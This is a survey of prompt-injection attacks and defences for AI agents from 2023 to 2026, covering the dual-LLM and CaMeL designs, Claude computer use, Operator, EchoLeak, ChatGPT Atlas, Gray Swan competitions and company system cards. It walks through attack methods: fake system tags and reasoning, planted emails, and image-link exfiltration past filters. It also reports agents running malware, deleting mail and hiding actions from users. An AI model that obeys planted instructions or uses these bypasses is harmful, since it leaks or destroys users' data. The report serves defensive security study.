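They accept that recognising attacks works up to a point, and that current models catch most old ones. But they argue that a model that guards against theft by treating every request to upload a file as suspect will sometimes treat its own user's requests that way, and its judgement will then replace the user's instruction.

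### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Before anyone published these defences, Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, made the opposite assumption, that any model reading untrusted text might "go rogue at any moment". He asked what assistant a developer could still build safely.

His design has two models. The privileged model talks to the user and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software, the controller, passes things between them. A request to summarise the latest email goes like this:

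1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

An instruction in the email can reach only the quarantined model, which cannot send or delete anything. The controller may pass on an answer directly if it can check that the answer is one of a few fixed options, such as "urgent" or "not urgent". For any free text, it must pass on a name that stands for the text, because the text itself might contain the attack.

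The user still reads whatever the quarantined model wrote, so an attacker can mislead them with a false summary or persuade them to paste private data into a website. Willison also worried that one programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model. He called his own solution "pretty bad" but preferred it to asking the user to approve every action, because people soon learn to click "OK" without reading.

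Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind found a flaw in the two-model design. Their paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps without reading the notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but an injection in the notes makes it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

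The researchers' own system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but also tracks where each piece of data came from. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants to send Bob a reminder, using the address in the last email:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model find the address in it, and sends the reminder there.
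2. A purpose-built interpreter, the software that executes the program, fetches the email and records that it came from outside.
3. The quarantined model returns an address. Since the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a rule that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't know the address, it can ask the user.

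The injection may still change the address in step 3, but it can't add a step to the program or make the address look trusted. The records attached to the data are called capabilities, and they resemble the idea Hardy drew from the overwritten billing file in 1988. CaMeL keeps these records outside the model, so the check works the same way however convincing the injection is.

The DeepMind researchers claim that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo and gives strong guarantees against unintended actions and data theft. Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed such guarantees. But the researchers say that prompt injection is still not solved. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, and the user has to decide whenever a rule doesn't settle the matter. Loose rules let data out, while strict ones bring back the constant approval requests that Willison had wanted to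 avoid. He pointed out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had fallen for a phishing email the month before, when he was tired from jet lag.

CaMeL also limits what the user can ask for. The privileged model has to write its program before either model reads the email, so the program can copy a list of tasks from a colleague's message into a calendar, but it can't carry out whatever instructions the message contains. The summary of an email can still be false, because the quarantined model writes it.

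*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts a program as a whole. If a sandbox allows email, an attacker can still use an injection to send private data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL checks where the contents of each message came from. The paper criticises CaMeL for writing its programs in a subset of Python, a flexible language whose behaviour is hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a simpler language made for security.

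Many developers will not want to build an interpreter. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (June 2025) collects simpler designs and applies them to ten examples, from an assistant that operates a computer to a software engineering agent. One of the patterns is Willison's two-model design. To illustrate another, Willison describes a user who asks an agent to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only yes or no, and ordinary code sends the files that got a yes.

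An injection in one file can't change the recipient or affect how another model judges the next file. At worst, it can change the model's answer about that file from no to yes. That would be enough for a stranger who has planted a fake invoice to get it sent to the accounting department.

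## Agent products, incidents and government tests, October 2024 to December 2025

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", which lets its model Claude operate a desktop computer much as a person would. The software sends Claude a screenshot, and Claude calculates how many pixels to move the cursor, sends a command to click or type, and receives a new screenshot. Most earlier agents could use only the tools a developer had connected, whereas this one could use any program on the machine, and anything on the screen could contain an injection.

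Claude was not yet very good at using a computer. It scored 14.9 percent on OSWorld, a set of computer tasks. That was about twice the next best model's score, but people generally score 70 to 75 percent. Still, Claude could already do things that would interest an attacker. Willison had it install software, and compile and run a small program.

### Anthropic's warning and the first attacks

In *Developing a computer use model*, published the same day, Anthropic named prompt injection as a concern because Claude would be reading screenshots from computers connected to the internet, and it told developers to take precautions. It said it was releasing the feature anyway because it thought it better to start dealing with the safety problems with this model than to add computer use for the first time to a much more dangerous one. Anthropic had placed this model at Level 2 on its AI Safety Level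 scale, below the levels it reserves for models that present catastrophic risks.

This is a reasonable argument for learning early. But a model that poses no catastrophic risk can still leak somebody's files, which harms the people who try the product. Anthropic accepted that its main worries about computer use were "present-day harms rather than future ones".

Anthropic had also trained the model to resist injection. In a description of that training quoted by Willison (2024), the company defines prompt injection as an attack by "a malicious user" and says the model had become better at recognising hostile prompts from users. This is direct injection, whereas the danger with screenshots comes from third parties. Anthropic's advice for computer use fitted that danger better. It recommended that developers run Claude on an isolated virtual machine, limit the data and websites it could reach,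 and keep a person involved in sensitive tasks.

Within three days, Johann Rehberger had used Claude to take over a computer. In Embrace the Red's *ZombAIs*, he describes preparing a program that connects a machine to his server so that he can control it remotely. He first tried injections meant to make Claude download the program with typed commands, but Claude flagged the address as untrusted. He then tried an approach closer to how criminals trick people, putting one sentence on a web page that presented the program as a support tool and asked the computer to download and open it.

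Claude clicked the link. It couldn't find the file in the downloads folder, so it searched for it, changed the file's permissions so that it could run, and ran it. The machine then connected to Rehberger's server.

The sentence on the page hadn't mentioned searching or permissions. Claude worked those steps out itself, as Bing Chat had found its own evidence against *The New York Times* in Greshake's tests, but this time the attacker gained control of a whole computer. Claude resisted the technical version of the attack and accepted the plain one, perhaps because it had learned what an attack usually looks like, though a few attempts can't establish that. Rehberger was attacking his own test machine and reported no success rate. Jason Martin of the security company HiddenLayer had published another attack on 24 October (Martin (2024), in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*),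 so at least two outsiders had successfully attacked the product in its first week.

### The US hijacking study

The US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the same version of Claude and published the results in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on 17 January 2025. The government has since renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

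The testers started from AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces, because outside researchers already used it and Claude had done well on it. They spent several days fixing bugs and adding attacker's goals that they considered more serious than the existing ones:

- In the tests of remote code execution, the agent had command-line access to a simulated computer, and the attacker wanted it to download and run a program from an untrusted address.
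- In the tests of mass data theft, the attacker wanted, for example, all of the user's cloud files.
- In the phishing test, the agent was supposed to send a personalised email to everyone the user had a meeting with, containing a link that claimed to lead to the meeting notes.

The agent often followed the malicious instructions in all three.

The institute's best-known result is that the best attack written specifically for this model succeeded 81 percent of the time in the office environment, compared with 11 percent for the strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks. Testers from the US institute and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, wrote the new attacks. They developed them on some of the user's tasks and measured them on others, so the higher figure doesn't come from fitting an attack to one request. The attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments,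 which the testers hadn't used in writing them.

A company that ran only the standard benchmark would have correctly seen a large improvement over the previous Claude, but it would not have learned that the improvement didn't extend to attacks that were new to the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same with 12 published defences later that year, after a government had already found it in a model that customers were using.

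The institute also looked at differences hidden by a single average. The average success rate across five of the attacker's goals was 57 percent. That figure gives equal weight to sending a stranger a harmless email and to emailing the user's five largest files to the attacker, deleting the originals, and sending the user a ransom demand. Attempts to run a malicious program often succeeded, and they were serious because running one can be the first step in an ordinary cyberattack. Theft of large amounts of data succeeded less often, but the testers warned that this was no reason to ignore it.

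When they tried every attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If each attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, at least one in 25 would almost always succeed, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time while others worked within a few tries. The 80 percent figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can send many emails at no cost, but most benchmarks, including AgentDojo, measured only the success rate for single attempts.

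### The 2025 competition

After the institutes' testers had attacked one model, Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in attacking AI systems, let anyone attack 22 models from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the contest, and the prizes totalled 171,800 dollars. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

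The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools and a rule that the attacker had to get the agent to break. In one, an attacker got a medical AI agent to disclose another patient's records. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, but they learned immediately whether an attempt had worked. An AI system judged the attempts first, and experts from the institutes decided appeals.

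Participants could type an attack as the user or plant it in something the agent would read, such as a log file. Planting it worked almost five times as often:

| Type of violation | Direct attack | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| Adopting a goal that conflicts with the rules | 7.0% | No figure |
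| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are shares of sessions, and a participant could make several attempts in each session. Only about 3.4 percent of individual attempts succeeded. Participants also chose where and how to attack, so the comparison between the columns isn't controlled. But the gap is large, and it's widest for actions, where agents differ most from chatbots. One likely reason is that companies had spent years training models to refuse bad requests from users, and much less time training them to refuse bad requests in data such as log files.

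Every model broke every type of rule at least once, though Claude models resisted best. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, two of which had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced a violation in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, depending on the model, and with ten attempts the rate approached 100 percent for most models. These rates are high partly because the organisers had picked attacks that already worked, but a real attacker could plausibly have a good collection of old attacks too.

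Attacks that beat the more resistant models usually beat the weaker ones too. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, so one injection may work on every product a customer runs on related models.

In the contest, more capable models were if anything slightly harder to attack, but the relationship was too weak to rely on. The earlier benchmarks had suggested the opposite. GPT-4.5 was roughly ten times the size of GPT-4o but did not show a matching gain in resistance. Reasoning for longer before acting made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant and made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3-mini.

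Some of the most common tricks imitated the format of the conversation. Participants wrapped new rules in fake system tags, or pretended that a new session had begun with different facts about the user. Others wrote fake reasoning in which the model had already approved the request. Ye and colleagues later isolated the same trick in the laboratory to study why it works, but the contest suggests that many attackers had discovered it without any theory. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a later contest that the US institute also worked on.

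### What companies reported about their own agents

OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, on 23 January 2025, six days after the US study. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the product's risks by whether the user, the model or the website might be "misaligned". Safety researchers normally use that word for models, but OpenAI applied it to websites too. In Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, Rehberger remarks that this resembles his own framing of the risks.

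OpenAI tested Operator on 31 injections that had worked on earlier versions. Without protection, the model followed 62 percent of them. Warnings in its prompt lowered this to 47 percent. The released model, which OpenAI had also trained to resist injections, followed 23 percent. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly worrying.

With only 31 cases, each one changes the rate by about three percentage points. OpenAI later moved Operator to its newer o3 model and reported that the rate had fallen from 23 to 20 percent, a difference of about one case. OpenAI also already knew about the cases, so the result can't show how the agent would do against a new attack.

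A second model watched the screen and paused Operator if it suspected an injection. This monitor caught 76 of 77 attempts from OpenAI's testing sessions. Its detection rate had been only 79 percent when one session turned up new attacks, and OpenAI raised it to 99 percent within a day. The company could improve the monitor quickly, but only after someone had found the attacks it missed.

The monitor wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. An agent looks at many screens, so if false alarms occurred at random, a task of 50 screens would trigger at least one about 15 percent of the time. OpenAI could not make the monitor much more sensitive without annoying its users.

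Operator also asked the user to confirm actions such as sending an email, refused banking tasks, and on some sensitive websites stopped whenever the user looked away. Rehberger still got it to leak user data.

In July OpenAI combined Operator's browser with a command line and connections to services such as Google Drive, and called the result ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives the share of attacks that each model resisted in the visual browser, so higher is better here:

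| Test | Operator with GPT-4o | Operator with o3 | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring irrelevant instructions on a page | 82% | 89% | 95% |
| Not leaking data already in the conversation | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Not fetching private data and leaking it | 58% | 75% | 67% |

The new agent was better at ignoring injected instructions in general but worse than its immediate predecessor in both tests of data theft. It failed a third of the tests in which it had to find the data first. OpenAI expected injection to do more harm in this product than in earlier ones because the agent had more tools available at once.

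These figures are for the model alone, without the monitors and confirmation requests around it. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, so that an injection couldn't extract information about the user from earlier conversations, and restricted the command line to downloading images and certain datasets. These limits reduced the damage an injection could do if it got past the model, as David C had recommended in 2023.

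### Claude in the browser

Anthropic followed in August 2025 with an extension that let Claude act in the Chrome browser, offered first to 1,000 paying users. Two days earlier, Willison (2025) had predicted that the whole idea of such an extension was "fatally flawed and cannot be built safely". Afterwards, he credited Anthropic with devoting most of its announcement to the risks.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reports 123 tests based on 29 attack scenarios. The new protections reduced the attack success rate from 23.6 percent to 11.2 percent. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for messages to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no confirmation was needed. Claude deleted the user's emails. With the new protections, it recognised the message as probable phishing.

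Anthropic ran all of these tests in a mode where Claude asks for little approval, so users who kept the normal confirmations had more protection than the figures suggest. It also tried four types of attack that only a browser agent would notice, such as instructions in invisible form fields or in the title of a tab. The new protections cut the success rate of these attacks from 35.7 percent to zero. However, four types is a very small sample, and Anthropic had designed protections with these in mind.

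By November, when it released its model Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had a tougher test. A program combined injection techniques that were known to work and made 100 attempts in each test environment, adapting as it went. Anthropic reported these success rates:

| Model | No safeguards | August's safeguards | New safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
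| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

Anthropic presented Opus 4.5 as its most resistant model, and the first column supports this. But the new safeguards made a much bigger difference than the new model. Sonnet 4 with the new safeguards was safer than Opus 4.5 with the old ones. The main addition was a better set of classifiers, which are separate programs that scan all untrusted content before Claude acts on it and change Claude's behaviour if they find an attack. Willison had objected to this kind of defence in 2022 because the model doing the checking can also be fooled. Anthropic's results don't rule that out, because its attacking program recombined known techniques, and a person might invent a new one.

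The 1.4 percent is also a rate per attack, so an attacker who keeps trying has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1 percent was still a "meaningful risk" and that the problem was "far from" solved.

These reports made injection testing a routine part of releasing an agent and gave outsiders figures they could cite against the company. Readers still couldn't use the figures to compare products, because OpenAI tested with old attacks it had collected itself, Anthropic used a program that searched for attacks, and each company chose what to publish.

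### EchoLeak

One of the most serious vulnerabilities of 2025 was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that mostly answered questions, unlike the agents companies were testing that could click and type. Copilot can read an employee's emails and files and use them in its answers. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft that a stranger could steal that material by sending a single email. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak.

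*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from what Aim Labs published. The stranger's email sits in the inbox until the employee asks Copilot about something related. Copilot then retrieves the email along with internal documents and puts them into one prompt. Following the email's instructions, Copilot puts the most sensitive details from the prompt into a web address in its answer.

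Microsoft had expected something of this kind and had several protections. The attack got past each in turn:

| Protection | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injections in incoming text | The instructions read like an ordinary request to the employee |
| A filter removed links to outside websites from answers | The link used a second way of writing links in Markdown, which the filter missed |
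| The user had to click a link before any data left | The address belonged to an image, which loaded by itself |
| Copilot could load images only from approved sites | A Microsoft Teams service on the approved list fetched the attacker's address |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it as a source. At most, the employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

Most of these techniques were already known. Rehberger had sent data out through image addresses in 2023, and he had bypassed Google's list of approved sites by using a Google service. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". The new elements were the target, Copilot, which had access to companies' internal documents, and the number of protections that failed together.

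Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and it and Aim Security made the flaw public on 11 June. Aim Security rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and customers did not need to do anything.

Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of an injection "weaponized" to steal data from a working AI product. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and other researchers had demonstrated data theft from Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Bard two years before. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" (Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*), which is fair if it means that the victim needn't open the email or click on anything. But the victim did have to ask Copilot a question that brought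 the email into the prompt.

Aim Labs called the underlying flaw an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company had caused the model to use data from inside it. It warned that any application built on a language model might have the same flaw if it accepted untrusted input. The history since 2023 shows that the warning is sound, though Aim Labs had a commercial interest in making it because it offered its own product as protection.

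Reddy and Gujral suggest labelling outside text with special tags and telling the model to obey nothing inside them. By then there was good evidence that such tags are weak against an attacker who adapts. They also suggest restricting how data can be used based on where it came from, which is closer to CaMeL and doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### The lethal trifecta, applied to Copilot

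On the day the companies disclosed EchoLeak, Willison wrote that "the lethal trifecta" had struck again. He explained the term in full on 16 June.

Copilot met all three of his conditions for data theft. It could read the employee's files, it retrieved emails from strangers, and its answers could load an image from the internet. Removing any one of these would have stopped the attack.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft reportedly gave companies an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Copilot may then miss a relevant email from a client. Microsoft also began to strip images and certain links from incoming text. These changes limit features that customers pay for, with the possible exception of the images.

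Willison's rule is appealing because a developer can apply it without knowing how well the model resists attacks. But it doesn't help the developer determine whether a condition holds. Microsoft had tried to eliminate the third condition with a link filter and a list of approved sites, and could reasonably have believed that it had succeeded. Data could still get out through one of Microsoft's own services, which had nothing to do with AI.

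The rule also covers only theft. Rehberger's attack on computer use needed only a web page and an agent that could run programs, not private data. The email about mailbox hygiene destroyed data without sending any of it to the attacker.

### Comet, Atlas and the word "unsolved"

Browser agents meet the three conditions almost by definition, because they read any page on the web, can send data to any site, and can see the user's accounts if the user is logged in. Brave, which makes a competing browser, disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's AI browser Comet in 2025 and later warned that indirect prompt injection threatened all such browsers, as Fortune (2025) reported. On 21 October its security team published examples of other companies' browser agents leaking private data. Brave had a commercial reason to criticise its rivals, but by then the AI companies' own tests also supported its warning.

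OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, that same day. Willison complained that he couldn't find a proper explanation of how it avoided prompt injection, and that its main defence seemed to be relying on the user to keep watch. The launch announcement mostly referred readers to the July system card.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, answered the next day in a post on X. He described new training, monitoring and overlapping safeguards, but wrote that "prompt injection remains a frontier, unsolved security problem". He expected attackers to spend significant time and money on it. He wrote that OpenAI's goal was for people to trust the agent as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague or friend. Fortune (2025) reported the statement a day later, bringing it to a general business audience.

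Willison (2025) went through the post point by point in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*. He welcomed the admission and liked that OpenAI could watch its whole user base for a new attack and block it quickly, though not in time to protect the first victims. He also approved of "logged out mode", in which the agent browses without access to the user's accounts, so an injection can do little more than waste time or mislead.

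Willison was less happy with the advice to use "logged in mode" for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Adding ingredients to a shopping cart would be fairly safe, but handling all of a user's email would not. The advice leaves a security decision to people who mostly don't know the risk exists. "Watch mode" was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user switched to something else. Willison tried it on GitHub and a bank's website, and the agent kept working both times.

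He also questioned the comparison with a trusted friend, because a friend who misuses someone's accounts faces consequences and an AI system doesn't. He repeated his objection that determined attackers will find any gap the safeguards leave. Fortune reported that in the weeks after the launch, several researchers manipulated Atlas with a few words hidden in a Google Doc or a clipboard link.

OpenAI published *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), an introduction for general readers, on 7 November, and *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a more technical account, on 22 December. The second describes a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. The model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which returns the full reasoning and actions the agent would produce in response. The model then revises the injection and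 tries again, several times, before settling on a final version. OpenAI rewards the model for successful attacks, so it gets better at them.

OpenAI hoped to find attacks before outsiders did, because outsiders can't see the agent's full reasoning. The attacking model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports. In one, an email planted in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, sent the resignation, and never wrote the reply.

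OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human experts "consistently outperform" automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI claimed only that its model had found attacks people had missed, so the two companies may both be right about their own systems. Neither published enough for outsiders to compare their results.

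In March 2023 OpenAI still hoped to solve prompt injection eventually. It now wrote that the problem, like scams and social engineering on the web, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It thought the nature of the attack made firm guarantees against it difficult, and aimed instead to make attacks steadily harder to carry out. It advised users to stay logged out where possible, check actions before confirming them, and avoid broad requests such as asking the agent to take whatever action their emails needed.

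The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reached a similar conclusion that month. In 2023, the agency's David C had written that there were no surefire mitigations yet, but in his December 2025 post he thought there might never be any. The news site Techzine noted in *OpenAI* that the agency and OpenAI agreed, citing TechCrunch's report of the warning. OpenAI put most of its effort into finding attacks and retraining the agent before criminals could use them, whereas the agency advised organisations to assume that some attacks would get through and to limit the damage, even where that meant giving the agent less to do.

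## Competitions, company tests and attacks on the open web, 2026

By the end of 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre both doubted that anyone would ever fully solve prompt injection. The 2026 test results were more encouraging, as attacks rarely succeeded against the best-defended models. But Anthropic had run or paid for many of the most encouraging tests, and outsiders got past its coding agent's defences within weeks. Security companies were also finding injections that scammers had put on real websites.

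### 272,000 attempts on 13 models

Gray Swan followed its 2025 competition with one devoted to indirect injection, and Dziemian and colleagues published the results in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. The agent used tools in 18 of them, for example to control devices in a house, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in 8. The attacker could write one piece of text that the agent would read.

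In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and give no hint of it in its final reply. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker uses text in a marketing email to tell the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a summary that looks complete, and so misses the deadline. None of the eight earlier benchmarks that Dziemian and colleagues list required attackers to hide what they did.

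Of 271,588 attack attempts, 8,648 (3.2 percent) succeeded. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They submitted 67,634, of which 12.8 percent succeeded.

Neither figure measures the risk that a particular product faces. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote their injection and knew which tool call they had to produce, while a stranger planting text on a web page would have to guess both. The organisers also asked companies to switch off the filters that some put around their models. These conditions make the rates too high for most real products, and Dziemian and colleagues describe them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, since more skilled attackers could have succeeded more often.

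The average also depends on which models and scenarios people chose to attack, and a few skilled participants influenced it disproportionately. A company would learn more from the results for its own model doing a similar job. But an agent that reads thousands of outside documents a day gives an attacker many chances, so even a low success rate per attempt can lead to successful attacks.

Attack success rates differed widely between models, at 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. Participants successfully attacked Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the final results, and Opus in 13. The low overall rate for Opus would offer little reassurance to a company whose product resembled one of those 13 scenarios.

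Anthropic had proposed the competition, and its models did best in it. The organisers gave the models random false names, different for each participant, so that participants could not deliberately go easier on one company's models.

A model's capability explained little of how often attacks on it succeeded. Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were slightly harder to attack, with a correlation of −0.31, but with only 13 models a correlation that weak could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Chinese model Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent, yet attacks worked 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. The organisers concluded, as they had in 2025, that a company's training methods matter more than capability.

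Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. Someone who finds a way past the best-defended model can therefore expect to get past many weaker ones. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model, so a single try doesn't reliably show whether an attack works.

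### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In another, simpler public test, Fernando Irarrázaval gave a secret to a test copy of OpenClaw, an AI assistant that could read his email, and challenged people to extract it by emailing the assistant. According to Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The attempts cost Irarrázaval $500 in model use, and Google suspended his account because it was receiving so much mail.

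The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6. A short list of rules in its prompt prohibited it from revealing the contents of the file that held the secret, and from running commands or sending out data because of something in an email.

The 6,000 failed attempts were not a random sample of possible attacks. They came from volunteers, many of whom presumably tried similar ideas, and the next attacker might know a better one. The true success rate could therefore be higher than 0.05 percent, the probable upper limit for a random sample, which statisticians get by dividing 3 by the number of trials. The task was also easier to defend than most, because Irarrázaval knew what attackers wanted and could forbid it explicitly. The owner of a working assistant wants it to act on some emails and can't list everything it shouldn't do.

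This is still a remarkable change from 2022, when GPT-3 obeyed a planted order even after a warning about it. Willison had noticed the change in his own use and credited the AI companies' training, but he still advised against deploying any system where an injection could do irreversible damage.

### The Opus 5 system card

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July. In the system card, Anthropic explained that it had stopped using the benchmark built from Gray Swan's 2025 competition because recent Claude models did so well that their scores no longer distinguished them. The replacement, also from Gray Swan, has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on a variety of models.

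| Model | Chance that one of 15 attempts succeeds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and its competitors' models as they were publicly available, possibly with safeguards, so the comparison doesn't obviously favour Claude. But the attacks were a fixed collection, and Anthropic itself warns in the same section that fixed collections can create false confidence. It therefore also used attackers that could revise their work:

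| Setting | Scenarios | Attempts at each | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 200 | 7.03% (23) | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Operating a computer | 14 | 200 | 7.14% (7) | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Web browser | 129 | 10 | 31.5% (81) | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

The percentages are shares of all attempts, and the numbers in brackets are counts of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. All of these models reasoned before acting.

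Opus 5 did far better than its predecessor in every setting. In the coding row, only 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, but repeated attempts eventually beat Opus 5 in almost a third of the scenarios, and in a tenth of the scenarios even with safeguards, so both measures are necessary. The attacking program had also been tuned on earlier models, and one tuned on Opus 5 itself might have found more attacks that worked.

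In the browser test, safeguards mattered more than the choice of model. Without them, attacks succeeded 29.7 percent of the time on Mythos 5 and 0.93 percent on Sonnet 5, a less capable model from the same company. Adding safeguards cut the success rate to zero on both models and from 31.5 to 0.08 percent on Opus 4.8.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented the zero result as a big deal, but noted that it holds only with the safeguards switched on. The result also covers only ten attempts per scenario. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that in an earlier Gray Swan test, attackers got through to Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred. Stopping that test at ten attempts would have missed almost half of the cases in which attackers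 succeeded within a hundred.

Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack its latest model directly and reported what they found. It was still setting up this programme for Opus 5 when it published the model's system card.

### Auto mode and the test with no successes

The strongest safeguard in the browser test was auto mode, which Anthropic also built into Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code can run commands on a programmer's computer, and it used to ask for permission first. In auto mode, software decides whether to allow them. A set of probes looks for planted instructions in whatever the agent has just fetched. A classifier then checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

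The pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* that the classifier receives the agent's tool calls but not their results, because the results might contain an injection aimed at the classifier. This design partly answers Willison's 2022 objection to using one model to guard another, and it resembles the supervising model that Greshake and colleagues considered in 2023. However, the classifier has to judge an action without seeing the text that prompted it.

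Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers on 14 August. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) argues that asking people for permission doesn't work. Users approved 97 percent of permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. Auto mode blocked the same commands 89 percent of the time. The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People might be more careful with their own work, but the 97 percent approval rate suggests that many are not.

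Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, added synthetic attacks to records of real coding sessions to see which ones the classifier missed. It missed 12 percent at first and 7 percent after Anthropic had improved it. Apollo's second test included attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement probably didn't come only from memorising examples.

Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test from a company called Trajectory Labs, which wrote 72 scenarios and did not show them to Anthropic. In each scenario, a successful attack would cause something irreversible, such as the theft of data or money, and the testers tried each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Claude Fable 5 in auto mode. Attacks succeeded 5.83 percent of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a similar mode of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

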